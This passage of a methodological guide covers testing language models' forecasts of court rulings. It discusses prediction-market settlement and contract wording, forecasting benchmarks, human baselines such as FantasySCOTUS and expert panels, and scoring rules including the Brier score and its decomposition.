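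Polymarket settles its markets through a system built around a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. A challenger must also put up a deposit. If the dispute continues, people who have committed UMA tokens to the system vote on the answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens, which gives voters a reason to side with the expected majority. Usually that should favor the correct answer, since it is the easiest one for strangers to agree on. If the criteria are badly worded, however, voters may try to predict each other's votes instead of reading the ruling.

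Testers can settle their own question from the court's document instead of depending on either system. They should compare the model's forecast with a market price only where "yes" means the same thing for both.

### Awkward contracts

The tariff decision shows how easily a plausible contract could have paid the wrong side. *A Puzzle about Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that the Court decided two cases together. Learning Resources had sued in a federal district court, and V.O.S. Selections in the Court of International Trade. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-250*, shows that the justices affirmed the judgment in the V.O.S. case. They vacated the judgment in *Learning Resources* and ordered that case dismissed because the district court had no jurisdiction.

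A contract on whether the Court would "reverse or vacate" in *Learning Resources* would therefore have resolved "yes" on the day the government lost. Both exchanges avoided this by naming the Federal Circuit's decision, which came from the V.O.S. case. Kalshi's template has separate blanks for the case and the decision, so someone could write the faulty contract without noticing.

The wording of the contracts was another weakness, though it turned out not to matter. The government had imposed "reciprocal" and "trafficking" tariffs under different orders and for different reasons, so the Court could have upheld one group and struck down the other. Adler, in *One Question, Two Tariffs*, describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a separate question about each group, while Polymarket put both into one contract. After a split ruling, Polymarket would have had to interpret whether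 the government had "prevailed". Good Judgment's "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, at first thought the reciprocal tariffs more likely to be struck down. Adler works for Good Judgment, which competes with the exchanges, but the criticism of the wording is sound.

*When prediction markets fail* describes a dispute among traders who had put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The market's resolution sources, "official information" and "a consensus of credible reporting", therefore supported different answers.

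Court rulings are less prone to this because nobody disputes what the Supreme Court's judgment is. But published summaries can misstate it, as two did with *Chatrie*, so a contract that settles by press consensus could resolve differently from one that settles by the Court's order.

### Inside information and regulation

Judges and their staff know a ruling before it is public, and the parties, their lawyers and often their insurers know about a settlement before it is public. Solflare's *How many Supreme Court justices will vote for Trump's tariffs?* includes Kalshi's conditions for a contract on that question. The conditions bar employees of the source agency, in this case the Supreme Court, from trading. They also bar anyone who holds important non-public information, which would include a lawyer who knew that a case was about to settle.

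Such bans only work if the exchange can detect violations. In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees these exchanges, issued an advisory on the subject, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An exchange had just closed two cases against its own members over alleged insider trading.

Leaked drafts and opinions can move a market's price long before the official ruling, even when they don't count toward the resolution. The rules of a Polymarket contract on the justices' votes, in Orrery's *Will 7 judges rule in favor of Trump's Tarriffs?*, exclude such leaks.

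Trading on inside information tends to make a price more accurate, so comparing it with the forecast of a model that has only the public record is unfair. The risk is probably greatest for settlements, because many people can know about one before it appears on the docket. A tester can reduce the risk by setting the comparison date well before the expected outcome and by checking for large price moves that no filing, hearing or news report explains. The written plan should include the rule for excluding cases with such moves, because deleting them all after seeing the results would introduce a new bias.

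Federal appeals courts have split over whether federal law shields the exchanges' sports contracts from state gambling laws. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker*, which lists 146 lawsuits, reports that the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi in April 2026 and the Ninth ruled against it in August. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that by 9 November the split was 2–1 and Utah had charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies. The CFTC sides with the exchanges and has sued Utah. In a 7 December brief, Kalshi accepted that the circuits disagree but asked the Supreme Court to wait because of the CFTC's new rules (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026; Gouker, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*, 2026). The dispute is mainly about sports, but if the exchanges lost access to whole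 states, fewer traders would set prices on court cases.

### How well calibrated the prices are

The available studies of market accuracy cover politics and economic policy rather than court rulings. *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project, measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies after grouping similar forecasts. For election markets, this error fell from about 6.8 percentage points five months before resolution to 3.3 points one day before. The markets' Brier scores were still very low because many election contracts concern candidates who are almost certain to lose or almost certain to win.

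Accuracy figures also depend heavily on when the analyst takes the price. Blockworks' *Predicting, resulting, zeros, and when not to trade* points out that one analyst's very favorable Brier score for Polymarket uses prices from one day before each event resolves, when the result of many events is nearly clear. Supreme Court rulings usually become public without such a build-up, and in early February Polymarket's traders still gave the government about a one-in-four chance in the tariff case. The last prices in court markets may well be less accurate than those in other markets as a result.

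Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that the company's superforecasters did better than Polymarket across 25 central bank decisions. Good Judgment sells those forecasts, and 25 decisions is a small sample. Central banks also announce their meeting dates and often signal their decisions, which courts do not.

A good calibration study of court markets would need many more contracts than these exchanges have offered. They had only dozens of legal markets in early 2026, and several could depend on a single ruling. The tariff case, for example, had contracts on the winner, the vote and the timing, and one surprise could affect all three prices.

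### How models compare with the market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which tests language models on questions from Kalshi before the answers are known. The results cover 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. An event can include many yes/no contracts, such as one for each team that might win a championship, but each event counts equally in the average score.

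A search model gathered news for each event, and the researchers gave all the forecasting models the same articles and the latest Kalshi prices. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolved, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning. The table covers the market and five of the models.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
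| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

GPT-5's lead over the market is 0.003, and each score has a margin of error of 0.006, so the two are tied. The models' better calibration did not make them profitable. A trader who used GPT-5's forecasts to bet $1 on every contract would have got back about 94 cents per dollar. Some models were more accurate than the market long before an event resolved, but the market was more accurate near the end, as Lee and colleagues also found.

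Prophet Arena has no legal category. Sports made up 76% of the events, and politics made up 7% (roughly 95 events). The results held up when the researchers balanced the categories, but that doesn't show how the models would do on a type of question that hardly appears in the data. The models are also more than a year old.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models received only the question, without search, news or a market price. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, always forecasting the base rate (the overall frequency of "yes") scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a clear but modest improvement. The larger of two older Qwen models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller did worse.

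These results don't show whether the models could beat the market, because the study didn't compare them with Polymarket's prices. The study also had no legal category, though about half of all the questions fell under "other", which may include some court cases. Politics had only 64 questions in the later period, and the Claude models scored between 0.165 and 0.219 on them.

The later period may not be a fair test either, because the study lists a knowledge cutoff after 30 June 2025 for three of the Claude models. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and got the best score of all, so memorized answers probably don't explain much of the improvement over the base rate.

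### When the model has seen the price

Matching or beating a market is weak evidence of a model's skill if the model started from the market's forecast. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 events using prompts with news, market prices, both or neither. On average, models did only slightly worse with prices alone than with both, and they did worst with neither. The main test includes prices, so a model's score there reflects the traders' forecasting as well as its own.

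The same issue affects ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. In July 2026 its organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time. Both the systems and the people received a market price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked how well a forecaster would do by submitting that price unchanged.

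ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.24 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and about 0.10 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085, so these models lost accuracy by changing it.

Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The calculation uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although the post describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate, and 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster that copied it.

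One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Such a close match doesn't prove that the model copied the prices, because two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree. Testers can learn more by changing the information they give the model.

The simplest way to check whether a model relies on the market price is to run each case twice, in separate conversations, with and without the price. If the model's accuracy depends on seeing the price, its score will drop in the run without it. The tester can also give the model a false price in some runs. Suppose the model answers 28% when the prompt gives a price of 25%, and 56% when it gives 60%. The forecast moved 28 points for a 35-point change in price, so the model is putting about 80% of its weight on the price.

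A third check is to average the model's forecast with the price and see whether the mixture beats the price alone. With *m* for the model's forecast and *q* for the price:

$$\text{Brier of the mixture}=\frac{\text{Brier}_m+\text{Brier}_q}{2}-\frac{\text{mean of }(m-q)^2}{4}$$

Suppose the market price has a Brier score of 0.18 and the model has a score of 0.20, where lower is better. If their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, averaging them gives a score of about 0.168, which is better than either alone. If they typically differ by 5 points, averaging them gives about 0.189, which is worse than the price alone. If the model only copies the price, the average has the same score as the price.

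*AIA Forecaster* reports that, on questions from actively traded markets, its system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A model can therefore be less accurate than the market and still add information. However, a combination can also improve on overconfident prices simply by pulling them toward 50%, which would help even if the other forecast were always 50%. The tester should compare the gain with the gain from mixing the price with a base rate, and should choose the weights before the courts rule.

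For court cases, the main forecast should come from a run with a fixed set of court documents and no market price. If the model can search the web, blocking the exchanges' websites isn't enough to hide the price, because newspapers and brokers quoted the odds throughout the tariff case. The tester can check the saved replies and retrieved pages for betting odds, and separately report the cases in which the model found them.

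## Comparing models with human forecasters and simple rules

Most pending cases have no betting market, so testers usually need other baselines. The easiest to apply is a rule that ignores the details of the case. According to Stiglitz, predicting a reversal in every Supreme Court case in the 2024–25 term would have been correct for 73% of the cases and 65% of the justices' individual votes. A model that got 73% of those cases right would only have matched this rule, though it might impress a reader who compared it with a coin flip.

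### Why "always reverse" works

The Supreme Court generally takes a case if at least four justices vote to hear it. It hears fewer than 70 cases a year, so a justice who thinks the lower court was right usually has little reason to take a case just to affirm the ruling. The docket therefore consists largely of rulings that several justices doubt. The pattern is weaker when lower courts disagree with each other, because the justices may take such a case just to settle the question, and they may agree with the ruling under review.

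Always predicting reversal would have failed for most of the Court's history. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, counted 16,718 affirmances and 11,291 reversals between 1816 and 2015. Reversal became the more common result only in recent decades. Affirmances were probably more common earlier partly because the justices had to hear many more appeals before Congress gave them control over most of their docket in 1925. A base rate for the Court therefore needs a time window, such as the previous ten terms, to adapt to such changes. A rule based on the most common result in the whole record would still predict "affirm" today.

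For the federal appeals courts, where reversals are rare, the equivalent rule is to predict that the judges will never reverse.

A tester who scores probabilities also has to turn the rule into a probability. Giving every case in the 2024–25 term a 100% chance of reversal would have produced a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Giving every case a 65% chance, roughly the reversal rate in the 2011 to 2016 terms, would have scored about 0.20.

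The choice of baseline can make a model's advantage look much larger than it is. Stiglitz's model had a Brier score of 0.17 on individual votes, and the paper compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain that every justice will vote to reverse. A forecaster who gave each vote a 61.5% chance of being a vote to reverse, the frequency in the 2011 to 2016 terms, would have scored about 0.23. The model's lead over that forecaster is only about a third as large.

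### The 2002 contest between a model and 83 experts

Four researchers compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists for every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues) and *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) both describe the comparison.

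The model used six facts about each case:

- the appeals court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner (the party asking for review)
- the type of respondent (the other party)
- whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build classification trees, which are flowcharts that lead from the facts of a case to a predicted vote. Justice O'Connor's tree predicted a vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. That term the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one about the law school and one about undergraduate admissions. All six facts the trees used were the same in both cases, so her tree made the same prediction for both. It correctly predicted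 her vote in the undergraduate case but not in the law school case.

The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. Each predicted the outcome of one or more cases in their own field, without discussing a case with the other experts assigned to it. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult any other source. The researchers posted all the forecasts online before oral argument. Every forecast was either "affirm" or "reverse", and a judgment that the Court vacated, or reversed even in part, counted as reversed.

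The model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75%. The experts made 171 predictions and got 59% right. On individual votes, accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The experts were least accurate in predicting the votes of O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, and this probably explains much of the gap in case results. They did better than the model on narrow procedural questions. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a dispute over whether an employer could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

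The 59% figure describes experts working alone. Stiglitz notes that the experts reach 66% if those assigned to each case vote. This apparently leaves out seven cases in which they split evenly, since the majority was right in 40 of the other 61. If the ties count as errors, the pooled experts score 59%. Martin and colleagues also calculated a figure of 65% by assuming that a tie-breaking expert would have been right as often as the average expert. If the model and the pooled experts were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crude model can match a small panel of specialists, but much weaker evidence that it can beat one.

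Both sides' scores are hard to interpret without the reversal rate for that term. If the Court had reversed as often as it did in 2024–25, a rule of always predicting reversal would have been right in about 50 of the 68 cases, one fewer than the model.

### A model for two centuries of cases

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that could handle retirements and new appointments, so they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. They tested it on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, training it only on terms before the one it was predicting.

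The model got 70.2% of cases right, compared with 67.5% for the ten-term rule. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers chose ten terms after seeing which window worked best. But the model's performance fell relative to both that rule and "always reverse" under Chief Justice Roberts, who joined the Court in 2005. For a tester interested in today's Court, the recent terms are more relevant than the average over two centuries.

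One of the model's inputs was the time since oral argument. This is legitimate if the forecaster updates the prediction while the case is pending, but it makes the result hard to compare with a forecast made on the day of the argument.

### FantasySCOTUS

FantasySCOTUS is a free online contest in which lawyers, students and others who follow the U.S. Supreme Court predict how each justice will vote. Players can change their predictions until the Court releases its decision. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analyzed 636,859 of these predicted votes, made by 7,284 players on 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms.

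The study's best-known accuracy figure, 80.8%, was the best result from 277,201 ways of combining the players' predictions. The winning method used the top 22 players by past record, required each to have predicted at least five cases, and gave the higher-ranked ones more weight. Every method used only information available before each decision, but nobody could have known in 2011 which method would do best. A simple majority of all players was right in 66.4% of cases, compared with 64.6% for always predicting reversal. The average across all the methods was about 74%, which is a better estimate of what a tester could expect from a sensible method chosen in advance.

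Most of that gain came from selecting players. Few had much of a record, since the median player took part in one term and only six players took part in all six terms. A tester who wants a strong human baseline should therefore recruit people who will forecast many cases, and keep their records from one term to the next.

In the 2024–25 term, the FantasySCOTUS crowd got 76.36% of cases right, down from 83.05% the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The winner, a political science student from Russia with no formal training in US law, earned 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, equivalent to 484 correct votes out of 495. He relied mainly on oral argument, especially friendly questions, because justices rarely help the side they will vote against.

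Stiglitz retrained the two older statistical models for the same term, after simplifying the one from 2002, so it is possible to compare all of them:

| Forecaster, 2024–25 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact model from 2002, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
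| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |

Neither of the older models did better than the rule on cases. The crowd barely did, getting 42 of 55 right when the rule would have got about 40, and Stiglitz's model got only about three more right than the crowd. The crowd was far better than everything else at predicting votes. A forecaster can do well in one column and worse in the other because the effect of a wrong vote depends on the case. Someone who misses two votes in a unanimous case still gets the result right, but a single miss in a 5–4 case can make the predicted result wrong.

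FantasySCOTUS also can't supply a probability directly, because players choose "affirm" or "reverse" for each justice. If every player thought a justice had a 60% chance of voting to reverse, all of them would pick "reverse", and the crowd would look certain. To compare Brier scores, a tester would have to estimate from earlier terms how often a justice votes to reverse when, say, 80% of players predict it.

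### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Ordinary lawsuits have no fantasy forecasting league, so the natural human baseline is a lawyer. The lawyers working on a case know it best, but they judge their chances poorly. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* summarizes a 2010 study, co-authored by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, of lawyers' predictions in civil and criminal cases.

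The researchers asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they would count as a success in a current case and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The average estimate was 64%, and 57% of the lawyers met their goal. The errors were much larger for low and high estimates. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less estimated 27% on average, yet 48% of them met their goal. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% estimated 81% on average, but only 63% of them met it.

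More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving an estimate didn't help. Women were somewhat better calibrated than men, mainly because they were less overconfident when they put their chances at about 65% to 75%.

These lawyers set their own goals and could influence the result, for example by settling, so the figures don't only measure how well lawyers predict judges. The lawyers were also representing one side, and in experiments, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tend to overestimate the strength of that side's case. A model that beats lawyers on their own cases may therefore do so partly because it has no client. Lawyers with no connection to the case would be a better comparison for measuring legal judgment, provided they receive the same question and resolution criteria as the model.

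### How tournaments make scores comparable

In a forecasting tournament, people and models answer different questions at different times, so a plain average of Brier scores favors those who pick easy questions or join late. Organizers can correct for this in several ways.

Researchers can compare two forecasters by scoring only the questions that both answered. This is the cleanest comparison, but it can discard most of the data. In the Supreme Court's 2016 term, the average FantasySCOTUS player predicted about 12 of 65 cases. Two players who each picked 12 cases at random would have about two in common.

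Testers can also score each forecast relative to the other entrants on the same question. Suppose a ruling surprises almost everyone, and one entrant has a Brier score of 0.30 when the average is 0.50. On an easy case, another entrant scores 0.04 when the average is 0.02. The second entrant has the better raw score but the worse relative score, because only the first beat the average. Relative scores depend on who else entered. The same forecasts would rank higher among beginners than among professionals, so testers can't compare relative scores from different tournaments. Prizes for the top few places also encourage entrants to exaggerate their confidence, since a cautious forecast rarely wins.

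A third method estimates how hard each question was. ForecastBench needs this because models enter months or years apart. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that it measures the difficulty of questions from prediction platforms by the Brier score of the market forecast. For questions that software generates from statistical series, where no market exists, it uses a two-way fixed effects model. In its basic form:

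$$b_{ij}=a_i+d_j+e_{ij}$$

Here *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, *a<sub>i</sub>* reflects the forecaster's skill, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the question's difficulty and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is the remainder. The organizers estimate all the skills and difficulties together, which lets them compare forecasters who never answered the same question.

Suppose human experts average 0.10 in a first round and a new model averages 0.15 in a second. An older model took part in both, averaging 0.12 in the first and 0.18 in the second. The calculation subtracts this 0.06 difference from the new model's score to adjust for harder questions. The adjusted score is 0.09, which is better than the humans' 0.10. But the older model may have done worse in the second round partly because its training data was more out of date by then. In that case, subtracting the full 0.06 would overstate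 the new model's skill.

Weighting forecasts by how long they stood, as described earlier for repeated forecasts on one case, corrects for differences in timing only if organizers also account for entrants who join late. For example, a case might take 300 days and end in reversal. One entrant gives reversal a 60% chance for the first 180 days and 90% for the last 120, and gets a time-weighted Brier score of 0.10. Another joins for the last 120 days, gives it 85% and scores about 0.02. The second entrant's score is much better, although the first had the better forecast on every day they both took part. Comparing them only on those days removes the problem.

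Organizers can combine the human forecasts into one, usually by taking the median or average. This reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so the combined forecast is harder to beat than a typical forecaster's. Organizers can also give more weight to people with strong records, as the best FantasySCOTUS methods do, provided those records come from earlier questions.

### Models and people on Metaculus and ForecastBench

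In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's report of likely parity came in July 2026, four months before the projected date.

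The human forecasts in this comparison are old, dating from July 2024. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so ranking them against each other depended entirely on models that linked the rounds. The site has two leaderboards. One gives models a plain prompt with no tools or market prices, and the other lets entrants use any method and includes market prices in the prompt. The first is more useful to a tester who wants to know how well a model forecasts by itself.

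Metaculus compares models with the combined forecast of its whole community and with a smaller group of professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in summer 2026, reports that by May the best general-purpose models were close to the community forecast but still well behind the professionals. Systems built specifically for forecasting do better. The post estimates that the best of them would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale by July, compared with 36 for the top professionals. The estimate of 31 comes from extending a trend line and adding an allowance for the systems' extra software.

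In the latest completed Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the next Cup, the same bot was in 40th place, and only two humans and two bots from the earlier top ten were in the top ten again. A Supreme Court term has about as many cases as a Cup has questions, so results from a single term can't reliably rank closely matched forecasters either.

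The questions on both sites cover many subjects, including swimming records and inflation expectations on ForecastBench and elections in Nepal in the Metaculus Cup. The results make it likely that a strong model can compete with good human forecasters on court cases, but they don't measure knowledge of procedure or of particular judges.

### The SCOTUSbot challenge

In the Good Judgment Open challenge, the public competed against *The Economist*'s models. This comes closer to a direct test because every question was about a pending Supreme Court case. According to Good Judgment Open, the magazine had asked language models about headline cases from the 2024–25 term, and then about several cases in the term that opened on 6 October 2025. The challenge was due to close on 1 July 2026.

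This format is useful for testing because the questions have public wording and closing dates, the site records people's forecasts before the rulings, and entrants give probabilities, unlike FantasySCOTUS players. But the sample is small, and it consists of headline cases, which attract the most commentary. Members of the public may also have seen the magazine's predictions before making their own, which would mean the two sets of forecasts aren't independent. People could also revise their forecasts until the Court ruled, so if the magazine questioned its models only once per case, the models should be compared with the human forecasts as they stood that day.

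### Setting up a fair comparison

The model and the human forecasters should answer the same questions with the same resolution criteria. If the forecasters can skip cases, the tester should compare scores only on the cases they answered and report which ones they skipped, because they may have avoided the hardest cases.

The model and the human forecasters should also make their predictions at the same time. In the 2024–25 comparison, Stiglitz's model made its predictions at the end of oral argument, while FantasySCOTUS players could wait for months. By then they may have had clues that no transcript contains. The justices usually divide the opinions from each monthly session fairly evenly, so once most opinions from a session are out, followers can often guess who is writing the rest and which side is likely to win. The contest keeps players' earlier predictions, so a tester could use the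 ones that stood on the day of the argument, which would probably lower the crowd's accuracy.

Giving people and models the same information is harder. The 2002 experts could read anything, while the model had only six facts about each case. That was a reasonable way to compare two methods, but not to find out whether the model made better use of the same evidence. For that, the tester can give both the same frozen documents and ask the people not to search. Lawyers will still remember earlier cases and gossip about the judges, just as a model retains what it learned in training. If the aim is to compare services that a client might buy, both sides should be free to search.

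A crowd's combined forecast should be compared with an ensemble, which combines several model forecasts. Suppose ten lawyers have an average Brier score of 0.22 and their forecasts on each case typically differ from the group's average by 20 percentage points. By the formula for averaging repeated runs, their combined forecast scores 0.18. A single run of a model that scores 0.20 is better than the average lawyer but worse than the group. If ten runs of that model differ by only 5 points, averaging them improves its score by just 0.0025, because they mostly repeat the same errors. Averaging several different models might improve the score more. The tester should report the single run next to the average individual and the ensemble next to the crowd, since a client choosing between a chatbot and one lawyer needs the first comparison and a firm that can convene a panel needs the second.

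For ordinary lawsuits, the tester will probably have to pay for the human baseline. Five lawyers who each spend half an hour on each of 60 cases would need 150 hours in total. If that is too expensive, the lawyers can forecast a random subset of the cases, which the tester should draw before seeing any of the model's answers.

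## Scoring the forecasts and measuring calibration

Once the rulings are in, a tester can compute a score in a few minutes. Interpreting it takes longer because a Supreme Court term has fewer than 70 outcomes, and a forecaster who has read nothing about the cases can still score fairly well.

### Why honest probabilities should score best

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score because he wanted a rule that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit.

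The proof that it works takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of reversal is *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is:

$$E = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$\;\;\;= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The reported probability doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points therefore worsens a forecaster's expected score by 0.01.

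Some sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. If the penalty is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Accuracy treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so it gives forecasters no reason to choose honestly between them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends accuracy as a sanity check at most.

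### A confident miss under two rules

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are again better.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
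| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the last three rows, while under the logarithmic score a single "impossible" outcome that happens ruins the whole test.

The choice of scoring rule can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose two models forecast ten appeals, nine of which end in affirmance. The first model gives affirmance a 99% chance every time, and the second gives it 70%. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

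The logarithmic score suits users who would act on the difference between 1% and 0.1%, but it is very sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes. Suppose a tester records 2% of outcomes wrongly, and a model forecasts events that are certain to happen. If the model gives them a probability of 99.9%, its average logarithmic score is 0.139, where lower is better. If it gives them 98%, its score is 0.098, so the recording errors make the less confident forecast score better. Under the Brier score, the two forecasts are nearly tied at about 0.020.

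For court cases, the Brier score is the better main measure, with the logarithmic score reported alongside it. The tester should specify in the written plan how to treat forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, for example by moving them to 1% and 99%.

### Win, loss or settlement

For a question with several answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors across all of them:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

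Here *o* is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that the plaintiff wins, a 30% chance that the plaintiff loses, and a 50% chance that the case settles.

| What happened | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff won | 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Plaintiff lost | 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Case settled | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.38 |

This version runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question it gives twice the usual score, because it counts the same error once for "yes" and again for "no". *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls the usual version the "half-Brier" score to avoid confusion. A tester comparing results from two studies should check that both used the same version.

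Giving each of the three answers a one-third chance always scores 0.667. If a test had the same mix of outcomes as the civil cases that Lera and colleagues collected (22% win, 44% loss, 34% settlement), a forecaster who gave those percentages as the probabilities every time would score 0.642. A score of 0.6 on such a test therefore shows only a little skill, though it would be very poor on a yes/no question.

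The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only proper rule with this property. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the other outcomes. Suppose two models each give settlement a 50% chance, and the case settles. A model that split the rest evenly between win and loss has a Brier score of 0.375, and one that put the rest on a win has a score of 0.50.

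### Splitting the score into parts

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score on yes/no questions is the sum of three parts. To calculate them, the tester groups the cases that received the same forecast. Group *k* holds a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the cases, its forecast is *p<sub>k</sub>*, and the event happened in a fraction *q<sub>k</sub>* of its cases. The event's frequency across all cases is *ȳ*.

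Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name:

$$\text{reliability}=\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, which is the main part of discrimination:

$$\text{resolution}=\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$$

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty equals *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) and depends only on the cases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this decomposition by applying the identity from the proof above to each group and then splitting up the remaining variance.

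Here is an invented model's record on 100 Supreme Court cases, 73 of which ended in reversal:

| Forecast of reversal | Cases | Reversed | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 (85%) | 0.00400 | 0.00576 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0 | 0.00016 |
| 30% | 20 | 9 (45%) | 0.00450 | 0.01568 |
| All | 100 | 73 (73%) | 0.00850 | 0.02160 |

Uncertainty is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.1971. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0085 − 0.0216 + 0.1971 = 0.184. The model is overconfident in both its high and low forecasts. Nearly three-quarters of its resolution comes from the 20 cases in which it gave reversal a low probability.

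*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes an interpretation by Siegert that makes the parts easier to remember. Replacing each forecast with the frequency in its group improves the score from 0.184 to 0.1755, and this improvement of 0.0085 is the miscalibration. Replacing all the forecasts with 73% gives a score of 0.1971. The resolution is the difference between 0.1971 and 0.1755.

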